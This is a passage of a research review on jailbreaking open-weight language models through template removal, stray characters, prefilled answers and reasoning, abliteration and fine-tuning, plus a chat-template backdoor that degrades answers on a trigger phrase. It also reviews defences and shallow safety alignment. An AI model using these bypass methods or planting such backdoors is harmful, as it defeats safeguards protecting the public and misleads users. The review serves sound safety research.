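Jiang and colleagues tested three defences on Vicuna. With the chat template removed, a standing instruction to behave responsibly cut the attack success rate, as judged by the classifier, from 40.4% to 16.3%. SafeDecoding, which changes how the software picks tokens, did not help; the rate was 55.0%.

Adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on examples of the attacks, worked much better. After five passes through the data, the attack success rate was 2.6% with no chat format but still 33.3% with another developer's format. After 20 passes, neither judge found any successful attacks in either case.

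Adversarial training lowered Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and instruction-following, from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues call this drop significant, and say it takes Vicuna from about the level of Llama-2-70B to below that of Llama-2-7B. But the standing instruction also lowered the score, to 6.07, and SafeDecoding lowered it to 5.93, so adversarial training gave far more protection for a similar drop.

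The training and test requests came from the same benchmark and used the same kinds of attack, so the results don't show whether the protection would work against an unfamiliar departure from the format. MT-Bench also isn't designed to detect whether the model has started refusing harmless requests because they sound dangerous.

### One stray character

A user can depart from the trained format by adding a single character. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) report that Vicuna stopped refusing when an error in another experiment left one whitespace character after the template. They then tested eight open-weight models on 100 AdvBench requests.

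The attack success rate rose in seven of the eight models. It went from 3% to 100% in Vicuna-7B, from 36% to 100% in Guanaco-7B, from 8% to 62% in ChatGLM-6B and from 21% to 58% in Mistral-7B. The rise was small in MPT-7B (15% to 21%), Llama-3-8B (0% to 3%) and Falcon-7B, which already complied with 73% of requests. Llama-2-7B stayed at 0%.

These rates are based only on whether an answer contains a refusal phrase. Lin and colleagues read 80 answers and agreed with the label on 74, but they defined harm broadly. For example, they count a spoof news report that the moon has landed on the White House as a success.

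Their explanation starts from pretraining. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually merge whitespace with the word after it, so a whitespace character seldom stands alone as a token. When one did in 10,000 samples of web text, the next token was most often part of a number. A number at the start of an answer often opens a list, and few refusals begin as lists. Consistent with this explanation, no model opened with a number in the trained format, but many did after the stray character.

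This is probably only part of the story, because many other characters weakened refusal too, and Lin and colleagues offer no evidence that numbers tend to follow them. One punctuation mark took Vicuna to 91%, and another took Mistral to 71%, higher than whitespace did. (Some of the resulting answers were gibberish.)

The Llama-2 results suggest a simpler explanation. Llama-2 has the same tokenizer as Vicuna and Guanaco, yet the stray character had no effect on it. Lin and colleagues found that Llama-2 begins every answer with that character anyway, so adding one doesn't create an unfamiliar context. They tested this explanation by fine-tuning Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary instructions, once with the character added and once without. The attack then succeeded on 23% of requests to the model trained with the character and 99% of requests to the one trained without it. Other punctuation still worked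 on both the original Vicuna and the model trained with the character. Whether a token ever appeared in that position during training seems to matter most.

The character's position matters a great deal, since putting the same character elsewhere in the prompt left Vicuna at 3%. In the model's input, a character after the assistant header is the first token of the answer, so this experiment also tests the shortest possible prefill.

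People can make this mistake by accident. When Lin and colleagues checked, only five of the eight models came with a template configuration, so users of the other three had to work out the format themselves.

### Tests from 2026

The models in both 2024 studies are now outdated, and newer tests are few and mostly cover small models. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested three released models of two to three billion parameters. On HarmBench, leaving out the chat format raised the attack success rate from 12.2% to 35.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 17.7% to 33.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 11.6% to 17.8% for Gemma-2-2B. All three increases are smaller than Llama-3-8B's in *ChatBug*.

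Budathoki and colleagues also removed parts of the format separately, and no single part explained the loss in all three models. For Qwen, removing one part did more damage (a 48.8% success rate) than removing the whole format (32.1%).

Their main experiment gives further evidence that refusal is partly tied to format. They trained each small model to imitate a larger one on harmless instructions, using either the chat format or plain text. They then tested Gemma on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. In the chat format, its attack success rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after chat-format training, but only to 19.2% after plain-text training. In plain text, the rate rose from 19.9% to 41.0% after plain-text training. Plain-text training therefore weakened refusal mainly in plain text, while chat-format training weakened it in both formats.

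In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For Qwen3-4B, removing the template reduced the share of StrongREJECT requests that got no harmful answer from 93.0% to 65.2%. Results were mixed for two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and the larger one did better without the template on two of three benchmarks.

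This is probably because the DeepSeek models rarely refused even with the template. Liu and colleagues gave all three models ordinary refusal training and measured the gap again. The table shows how many percentage points of protection each model lost without its template, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Model | As released | After ordinary refusal training | After Liu and colleagues' training |
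|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.2 | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −1.3 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 12.9 |

Refusal training made the two DeepSeek models much safer in the trained format but helped less outside it. For these models, this is close to a controlled demonstration that safety training can make a model's safety depend on format.

Liu and colleagues' remedy supplies what ordinary training leaves out. They run each harmful example through the model twice, the second time blocking the model's access to the template tokens, and train it to give the same refusal both times:

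$$-\log P_M(r \mid T(q)) \;-\; \alpha \log P_M(r \mid q)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. On the 7B model, this step alone cut the gap from 12.8 points to 4.8, but it also lowered the average score on tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding by 1.4 points. The full method adds harmless requests that contain alarming words, to discourage needless refusals. It worked less well on Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning (see the table), but with reinforcement learning it cut that model's gap from 13.5 points to 5.4.

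Small differences in these results mean little, because the judge agreed with human experts only 77% of the time on 150 answers from a model without the extra safety training. Liu and colleagues describe a template that includes an instruction to reason before answering, so some of the gap may come from removing that instruction rather than the markers around it.

### Separate channels for reasoning and answers

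Newer templates have more structure that a user can break. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models write their reasoning in an "analysis" channel and their reply in a "final" channel, as *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) describes. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the models resist known jailbreaks about as well as OpenAI's closed o4-mini, but that test adds jailbreak wording to the request and doesn't break the format.

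Few published tests remove or replace a two-channel format. *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that studies of tampering with open-weight models rarely state whether reasoning was on, although this setting measurably changes the outcome and an attacker can choose it.

Departing from the usual format can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it, and it is hard to predict which will happen. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that reasoning does not consistently improve a model's decisions about harmful requests. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), cutting the reasoning short made some poorly aligned models refuse more often. The largest model in either of the 2026 format studies has 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a leading open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on its template.

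### The template as a safeguard and as a risk

The template surrounds every message, so it is also a convenient place to put safety wording. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) wrote templates that strip role markers from the user's message and label it as untrusted. They combined these templates with a safety-oriented system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) and tested one model from each family on 100 jailbreak prompts. Refusals of malicious prompts rose by an average of 12.5% compared with the unprotected models.

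That is a modest gain, whether it is in percentage points or a relative increase, from a measure that needs no training. None of the models refused any of 100 harmless prompts, but those were factual questions from a reading-comprehension test, which a model would have little reason to refuse. Safety wording may raise refusals more when it is placed inside the reasoning. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports that one sentence at the start of the reasoning raised refusals of unsafe requests by over 40% in models from the R1 family.

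Both measures help when one person controls the software and another types the message. A clinic that runs an open-weight chatbot can put safety wording in the template, where patients cannot change it. Someone who runs the model themselves can delete the wording, because the template is ordinary text stored alongside the weights. Leaving out the template, as in the *ChatBug* experiments, also removes the wording.

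The local user is at risk when someone else has edited the template. Many people download models as GGUF files, which bundle compressed weights with a template. Volunteers often make these files instead of the original developer. The template is a small program that runs every time the model receives a message. Fogel and colleagues showed that a distributor can add hidden instructions to it that take effect only when the user's message contains a chosen phrase.

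Across 18 models, the altered templates cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase appeared. Without the phrase, accuracy changed by less than two points. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Models that follow instructions well were generally more affected. Llama-3.1-70B got almost every question wrong, while Llama-3.2-1B still answered 19% correctly. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, scanned one of the altered files and raised no warning.

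A user can detect this tampering by comparing the template in a downloaded file with the developer's published version, although harmless customisations will also show up as differences. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, said users are responsible for checking what they download.

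## Surveys of released models whose answer is begun for them

The stray character in Lin and colleagues' experiment was a one-token prefill. A local user can just as easily begin the model's answer with a phrase or a paragraph, and since 2023 researchers have measured how often released models then continue with a harmful answer. When researchers tried enough different openings, most open-weight models gave harmful answers to more than 90% of harmful requests.

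### What a prefill changes in the probabilities

As before, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ stands for the $k$ tokens that the user supplies. Let $y_{k+1:n}$ be the rest of the answer, which the model generates. The same model could have written the whole text unaided, with probability

$$P_M(\hat{y}_{1:k},\, y_{k+1:n} \mid x) = P_M(\hat{y}_{1:k} \mid x)\; P_M(y_{k+1:n} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The chance that a model gives a particular answer is the chance that it starts with that answer's opening, multiplied by the chance that it then continues with the rest. A prefill sets the first chance to 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

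A model can therefore refuse almost every direct request and still have little resistance to prefills. If safety training only made the model unlikely to begin its answer by agreeing, the user can get around that training by writing the beginning themselves.

To isolate what the prefill adds, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) subtracts the rate at which the model complies anyway:

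$$P(\text{comply} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x)$$

Without the subtraction, a model that rarely refuses anything would look especially vulnerable to prefills.

### From two model families to fifty models

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, first showed the effect on Llama-2 and Vicuna, using 485 AdvBench requests. According to Meta's Llama Guard classifier, Llama-2-13B gave harmful answers to none of the requests when asked directly, to 23% after an opening that agreed to the request, and to 51% after a longer opening written for each request. With the longer opening, the smaller Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 66%, so greater size seemed to help a model resist. Vicuna gave harmful answers to about 85% with either opening. One of the researchers also read Llama-2-7B's answers and judged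 91% of them harmful. Llama Guard had missed about a third of these, apparently because they contained apologies or warnings as well as harmful text.

Most of the studies that followed tested a few models with one or two kinds of opening. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published a survey of 50 open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai. Some of these were base models, which never had refusal training. The survey used 23 prefill strategies, none designed for a particular model, with five variants of each strategy for every request. The 179 requests came from ClearHarm, a benchmark of unambiguously harmful questions, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each model therefore gave 115 prefilled answers per request, or more than 20,000 in all.

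Two judge models scored every answer without seeing the prefill. One, a safety model from OpenAI, rated from 0 to 5 how much the answer would help with the harmful request, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a success. The other, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, labelled each answer as harmful or not. The main results count an answer as a success only if OpenAI's model rated it 4 or 5 and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful.

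Let $S(r,a,v)$ be 1 if the answer to request $r$ succeeds with variant $v$ of strategy $a$, and 0 otherwise. Over the set $\mathcal{R}$ of requests, Struppek and colleagues report two rates:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r}\max_{a,v} S(r,a,v) \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\max_{a}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r}\max_{v} S(r,a,v)$$

The any-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 prefills succeeds. The best-strategy rate is the share for which the single most successful strategy works, with five tries per request. If one strategy succeeds on half of the requests and another succeeds on the other half, the best-strategy rate is 50% and the any-strategy rate is 100%.

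To match the any-strategy rate, a user would have to try every prefill on every request and recognise the useful answer. The rate is therefore an upper bound on what a persistent user can get from these prefills, though other prefills could do better. The best-strategy rate is closer to what a user would get after reading which strategy works best on the model.

Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. They split these answers into 23 groups of five and compared the best group with the best prefill strategy. Both conditions had the same number of attempts, so the difference between them isn't due to resampling.

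| Model | Direct, 5 tries | Direct, 115 tries | Best strategy, 5 tries | Any strategy, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b (prefill in the final channel) | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
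| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking shows the effect of prefilling most clearly. Asking directly 115 times succeeded for 9% of requests, while trying 115 prefills succeeded for all of them. Most of the 99.4% of requests that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1 needed no prefill. On StrongREJECT, which covers a wider range of harms, the success rates with prefilling were mostly somewhat lower, but still much higher than those for direct requests.

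The baselines for Meta's models are puzzling. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 80.5% of StrongREJECT requests in 115 direct attempts. Angell and colleagues, who made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests from the same benchmark, found a rate of 11% for the same model. The judges and decoding settings differed, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain a sevenfold gap. A different chat template could have caused it, though this is a guess. Until someone explains the gap, the Llama results are poor evidence of how much a prefill adds.

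### How far the judges can be trusted

Each request gets 115 answers, so the judges have 115 chances to wrongly report a success. Qwen3-Next Thinking gave more than 20,000 answers to the 179 direct requests, and the two judges together found a success on only one request, so they evidently don't mistake plain refusals for harmful help. Prefilled answers may be harder to judge because they can mix agreement, warnings and partial information.

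Qwen3-Next Thinking's apparent robustness depends on the scoring rule. Its best-strategy rate is 32% when both judges must agree, but 88% by OpenAI's judge alone and 97% by Qwen3Guard alone, so the two judges must often have counted different answers. The model may be more resistant than the others, whose rates fall much less under the stricter rule, but how much more is uncertain.

Struppek and colleagues relied on automated judges throughout. They inspected some answers by hand and found that the judges had made a few errors in both directions, which they think didn't affect the overall pattern. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, because that would take sensitive expertise. They expect most to be largely correct, since the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That guess is reasonable for widely known facts but weaker for unusual technical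 details, and Vega and colleagues had noticed that some of their successful answers were very general or possibly wrong. The ClearHarm requests are also mostly simple requests for information, so the results might differ for requests to solve a specific technical problem.

### What the opening contains, and the size of the model

Across six recent models, beginning the answer with a generic agreement to help succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests, even with five variants to try. An agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%, and the three most effective strategies averaged between 67% and 74%. Openings that scrambled the text, for example by reversing it, were among the least effective.

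A test that used only "Sure, here is" would therefore greatly underestimate what a prefill can do to these models. The results also count against the simple account that a model refuses unless something other than a refusal fills the first few positions of its answer. A generic agreement fills those positions as well as a specific one does, yet many recent models still turn back to refusal after it. They do so less often when the text is already about the harmful subject.

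Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen3 family, the any-strategy rate was 92% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 98% for the 32-billion model. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but the best-strategy rate showed no steady trend either. It fell from 82% at 0.6 billion parameters to 55% at 14 billion, then returned to 82% at 32 billion. In the later Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, larger models were less robust, with the any-strategy rate rising from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion.

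A small model may also fail to give a harmful answer because it doesn't know enough, and the judges count that as a failed attack. Larger models could therefore be slightly better at refusing than the attack success rates suggest. Still, the early impression from Llama-2 that larger models resist prefills better has not held up.

### Models that reason before they answer

Most leading open-weight models now write out reasoning before their final reply, so a user can prefill either part. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the start of the reasoning. With DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the harmful text from successful attacks typically appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the final reply was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues still counted these attacks as successes.

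That seems right for a local user, because the software shows all of the text and instructions are equally useful whatever label they appear under. Struppek and colleagues found that the harmful passages they read were usually well organised, often as numbered steps or working code. *HarmThoughts* (2026) gives related evidence from 1,018 answers by four open reasoning models to jailbreak prompts, so its figures don't describe ordinary use. Its annotations mark 69% of the sentences in the reasoning as harmful, and more than nine in ten of those carry out the request in some way, rather than only give reasons to comply.

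Counting harmful text in the reasoning as a success changes what the success rate measures. A model that writes a harmful plan in its reasoning and then refuses has failed to protect the public from a local user, who can read the plan, though its refusal training still works in the final answer. That refusal might be enough on a hosted service that hides the reasoning. Counting the reasoning also raises the baselines. When Qwen3-32B reasoned, 115 direct attempts drew harmful text for 66% of requests, compared with 9% when it skipped the reasoning. Much of the harmful text in its responses to direct requests was probably in the reasoning. Separate rates for the reasoning and the final answer would show how often each contains harmful text.

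OpenAI's gpt-oss models show the opposite pattern. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the analysis channel, where these models reason, at least one of the 115 prefills succeeded on only 25% of requests to gpt-oss-120b. The model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When they instead prefilled the final channel, with no reasoning before it, at least one prefill succeeded on 99% or more of requests to both gpt-oss models. Even without a prefill, skipping the reasoning raised the success rate of direct requests to gpt-oss-120b from 0.6% to 29.6%. Much of these models' refusal seems to depend on their reasoning, which a user who controls the transcript can skip.

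Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, separated the reasoning from the final reply more carefully. They sent 100 AdvBench requests to three models, of which only DeepSeek V4 Flash, released in April 2026, is open-weight. A model without safety training wrote a complete piece of harmful reasoning for each request. They supplied this reasoning, the opening of the final reply, or both, and scored only what the tested model then wrote.

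| Text supplied | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Generic opening | 19% | 78% | 1% |
| Request-specific opening | 56% | 83% | 1% |
| Reasoning only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Reasoning and generic opening | 65% | 99% | 1% |
| Reasoning and request-specific opening | 76% | 97% | 0% |

Supplied reasoning had no effect by itself but made an opening much more effective. Brůna and colleagues' explanation is that the reasoning ended with a complete sentence, which many continuations could plausibly follow, including a refusal. An opening that stops mid-sentence leaves far fewer. They did not measure the next-token probabilities, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits the results.

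The finding does not necessarily contradict the high success rates that Struppek and colleagues got by prefilling reasoning, because the two studies measured different things. Struppek and colleagues started the reasoning, let the model continue it and counted harmful text there, whereas Brůna and colleagues supplied finished reasoning and assessed the final reply. Both results are consistent with models that write harmful reasoning and then refuse. Some models, however, do not reliably recover from harmful reasoning. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored below 8 out of 100 for safety when it had to continue its own unsafe reasoning.

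Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always resisted prefills, which is the best sign so far that a model can do so. Brůna and colleagues take this as proof that the weakness is fixable, but Haiku runs on Anthropic's servers, where other safeguards may have contributed. It is also unclear how the model itself would resist prefills. It may recognise text it did not write, but in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), almost every model did little better than chance at spotting inserted text unless the question mentioned that someone might have inserted it. Brůna and colleagues also used a small sample and had DeepSeek V4 Flash judge all the answers, including its own. One of the researchers rescored 100 answers by hand and agreed with DeepSeek's judgment on 92.

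### The cost to the model's abilities

A prefill would be less dangerous if it also made the model less capable. Struppek and colleagues tested for this effect on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Without a prefill, gpt-oss-120b solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems. With a prefill in the final channel and no reasoning, its accuracy on these problems fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every prefill strategy. Its accuracy on the science questions fell by an average of 14.8 points.

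The missing reasoning probably caused most of this damage. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy on mathematics except under strategies that disrupt the flow of the text. When Struppek and colleagues designed a prefill specifically for gpt-oss, it succeeded on 92% of harmful requests and lowered the model's mathematics accuracy by only 4.8 points. A prefill tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the success rate on that model from 32% to 55%. Loss of ability is therefore a weak safeguard, since a user can avoid most of it with some effort.

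Struppek and colleagues add that many harmful requests call for facts and need little reasoning, which is true of most of the requests they tested. Finding a new software vulnerability or fixing a failed chemical procedure takes more reasoning, so a drop of 30 points in problem-solving could matter there.

### Prefilling compared with abliteration

A user who controls the weights can remove refusal by abliteration and then ask directly. Struppek and colleagues tried this with three models, making each request five times. The abliterated models gave a harmful answer to 78.2% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for gpt-oss-120b.

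With five attempts allowed for each method, abliteration did better on all three models than prefilling, whose best-strategy rates are 32.4%, 87.2% and 90.5%. The paper describes the abliteration rates as roughly equal to the any-strategy rates for prefilling, which are 75.4%, 97.2% and 100%, but those come from 115 attempts.

Whether prefilling or abliteration produced better answers depended on the model. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare each method's most helpful answer to each request for clarity, completeness and depth. GPT-5.2 rated the prefilled answer higher in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but rated the abliterated model's answer higher in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The prefilled answers had an advantage because each was the best of up to 115, while each answer from the abliterated model was the best of five. The Qwen results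 are therefore more convincing than the gpt-oss result.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also found abliteration much more effective than a generic prefill on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which is unsurprising because generic agreement does poorly elsewhere. Combining the two methods helped most on some of the smaller models. In July 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reported that abliterated open-weight models had almost no guardrails left.

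### Models released since the survey

No later survey matches the February one in breadth, but FAR.AI, the nonprofit where Struppek and colleagues work, has since tested two leading open-weight models individually. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism through DeepSeek's official interface. The model refused every direct request, but 99.6% of attempts with a prefill succeeded. Under attack, the model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

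Two other attacks in the same test changed only the text sent to the model, and they succeeded 100% and 99.6% of the time. They took about 15 and 45 minutes of work, compared with 150 for the prefill. One was a publicly shared jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes. For this model, control over the start of the answer added almost nothing to what a customer of the hosted service could already do.

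The newest result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when they began every answer with the same short text. A fixed opening can evidently be very effective, even though one that only expresses generic agreement usually isn't. The requests differ from those in the February survey, so we can't infer a trend from the two sets of results, but there is no sign here that newer models resist prefills better.

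Moonshot also reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Unlike refusal, this safeguard doesn't depend on who writes the start of the answer. The model still complied with prefilled requests about cyberattacks, but the compliance rate doesn't measure how much less useful the reduction made its help.

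## Token-by-token comparisons of base and safety-trained models

Supplying the first few tokens of the answer can make a model that refuses almost every direct request comply with most of them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give the best-known explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained models with their base models, one output token at a time, and concluded that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. In their terms, a deeply aligned model would return to refusing even after its answer had started to comply with a harmful request.

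An extreme case from their paper shows the logic. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to the request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Suppose that safety training cuts the probability of $h_1$ to zero and changes nothing else, and that the model always completes the harmful answer once $h_1$ is in place. Then

$$P_M(h\mid x)=P_M(h_1\mid x)\times P_M(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)=0\times 1=0$$

A tester who only asks directly will never see this answer, however many samples they draw, but typing $h_1$ produces it every time. No real model is this extreme, but the experiments below suggest that some come fairly close.

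### Refusals with stock openings

The models that Qi and colleagues studied almost always began their refusals with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The chat version of Google's Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Qi and colleagues then gave such openings to the base versions of both models, which had no refusal training. GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

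| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests when no opening was supplied. By this measure, an opening apology of five or six words made the base models about as safe as their developers' safety training did.

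This prefill works against the user. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely then give the instructions, and a base model learns that pattern from ordinary text. Most of the measured benefit of safety training could come just from making such an opening likely. The experiment shows that this shortcut is possible, but not that training Llama-2 or Gemma worked this way. The strict scoring does not count answers rated 4 as harmful, so the base models may have been somewhat less safe than the table suggests.

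### Measuring the change at each token

To see whether training had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how much the next-token probabilities differed between each base model and its safety-trained version. They used the KL divergence. If $Q$ is the distribution before safety training and $P$ the distribution after it, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

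where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the distributions are identical, and large if $P$ often picks tokens that are rare under $Q$.

In an invented example, the answer to a harmful request can start only with "Sure", "Here" or "I". The base model gives these probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and safety training changes them to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95. The divergence is

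$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.70}+0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.25}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.66$$

Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the next token might be "the", "a" or "some". If their probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 before safety training and 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07 after it, the divergence is only 0.007. Safety training has changed the start of the answer much more than its continuation.

To compare the models on harmful answers, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write one for each HEx-PHI instruction. At position $k$, the base and safety-trained models received the same request and the same first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once some harmful text was in place, the safety-trained models' predictions were fairly similar to the base models'.

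If that is right, a short harmful opening should remove most of the protection. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the first tokens of the same harmful answers and letting the safety-trained models continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers when no tokens were supplied, but it gave them 42.1% of the time with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Most of the increase comes from the first five tokens, as the hypothesis predicts. But the curve then levels off at 57%, while the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests without a harmful opening. If safety training had not affected the later tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat should have continued a harmful answer about as readily as its base model. This suggests that the chat model still has some resistance 40 tokens into an answer, though the comparison is rough because the two models receive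 their requests in different formats.

### How fine-tuning undoes refusal

Someone who has the weights can also train the model further. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful requests and answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They also tracked the training loss at each token position. The loss for a token is $-\ln P_M(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, so a token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.7 and one with probability 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. The losses were highest at the start of the harmful answers, where the model had put most of its probability on a refusal. These high losses produced large updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the early positions. It makes sense that as few as six updates were enough if they only had to change how answers begin.

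However, harmless training data gave a similar pattern. Chat models often open with "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in many datasets go straight to the answer, so the early tokens again have high losses. After ten updates on a dataset of dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 22.1% of requests, and more than 600 updates raised this only to 25.5%. Large early changes are therefore a general result of training a model on answers that start differently from its own, and the model can lose refusal as a side effect. Starting the training with smaller updates cut harmful answers from 23.4% to 3.8% for the summaries, but made no difference when the training data were harmful.

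A stronger test is to hold the early tokens in place during fine-tuning and see whether refusal survives. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual loss with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln r_t\right),\qquad r_t=\frac{P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{P_{\text{safe}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model during fine-tuning, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety-trained model it started from, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The ratio $r_t$ shows how much more probable fine-tuning has made a token, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the objective resists the change. Working out the gradient shows that the new objective multiplies each token's ordinary update by

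$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

At the start, $r_t=1$ and $w_t=1$, so training proceeds as usual. Once a token has become ten times more probable, $\beta_t=2$ gives $w_t=0.02$, which almost stops further change, while $\beta_t=0.1$ gives $w_t=0.89$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. They compared this with using the same value for every token. The second column of the table gives harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmful examples, and the third gives accuracy after a separate run on school mathematics problems.

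| Constraint on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Weak on all tokens | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Stronger on the first five, weak on the rest | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Strong on all tokens | 0.5% | 2.1% |

The second and third rows differ only in how the objective treats the first five tokens, and that change prevents nearly all of the harmful answers. The result for Gemma was similar, with 1.9% of answers harmful under the constraint and 81.6% without it. The constraint also depends on smaller updates at the start of training, without which Llama-2's rate of harmful answers was 29.1%.

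This shows that keeping the opening intact is enough to keep ordinary answers safe, but it is much weaker evidence about the later tokens. A model that still opens with a refusal will usually continue it, as even the base models did, so fine-tuning could have made the later tokens far more harmful without affecting these scores. Prefilling responses after the constrained fine-tuning would test this directly. It would also help to reverse the arrangement and strongly constrain every token except the first five.

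The constraint is useful to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company chooses the training objective, but it offers no protection on a local machine, where the user chooses the objective.

### Style, safety and the superficial alignment hypothesis

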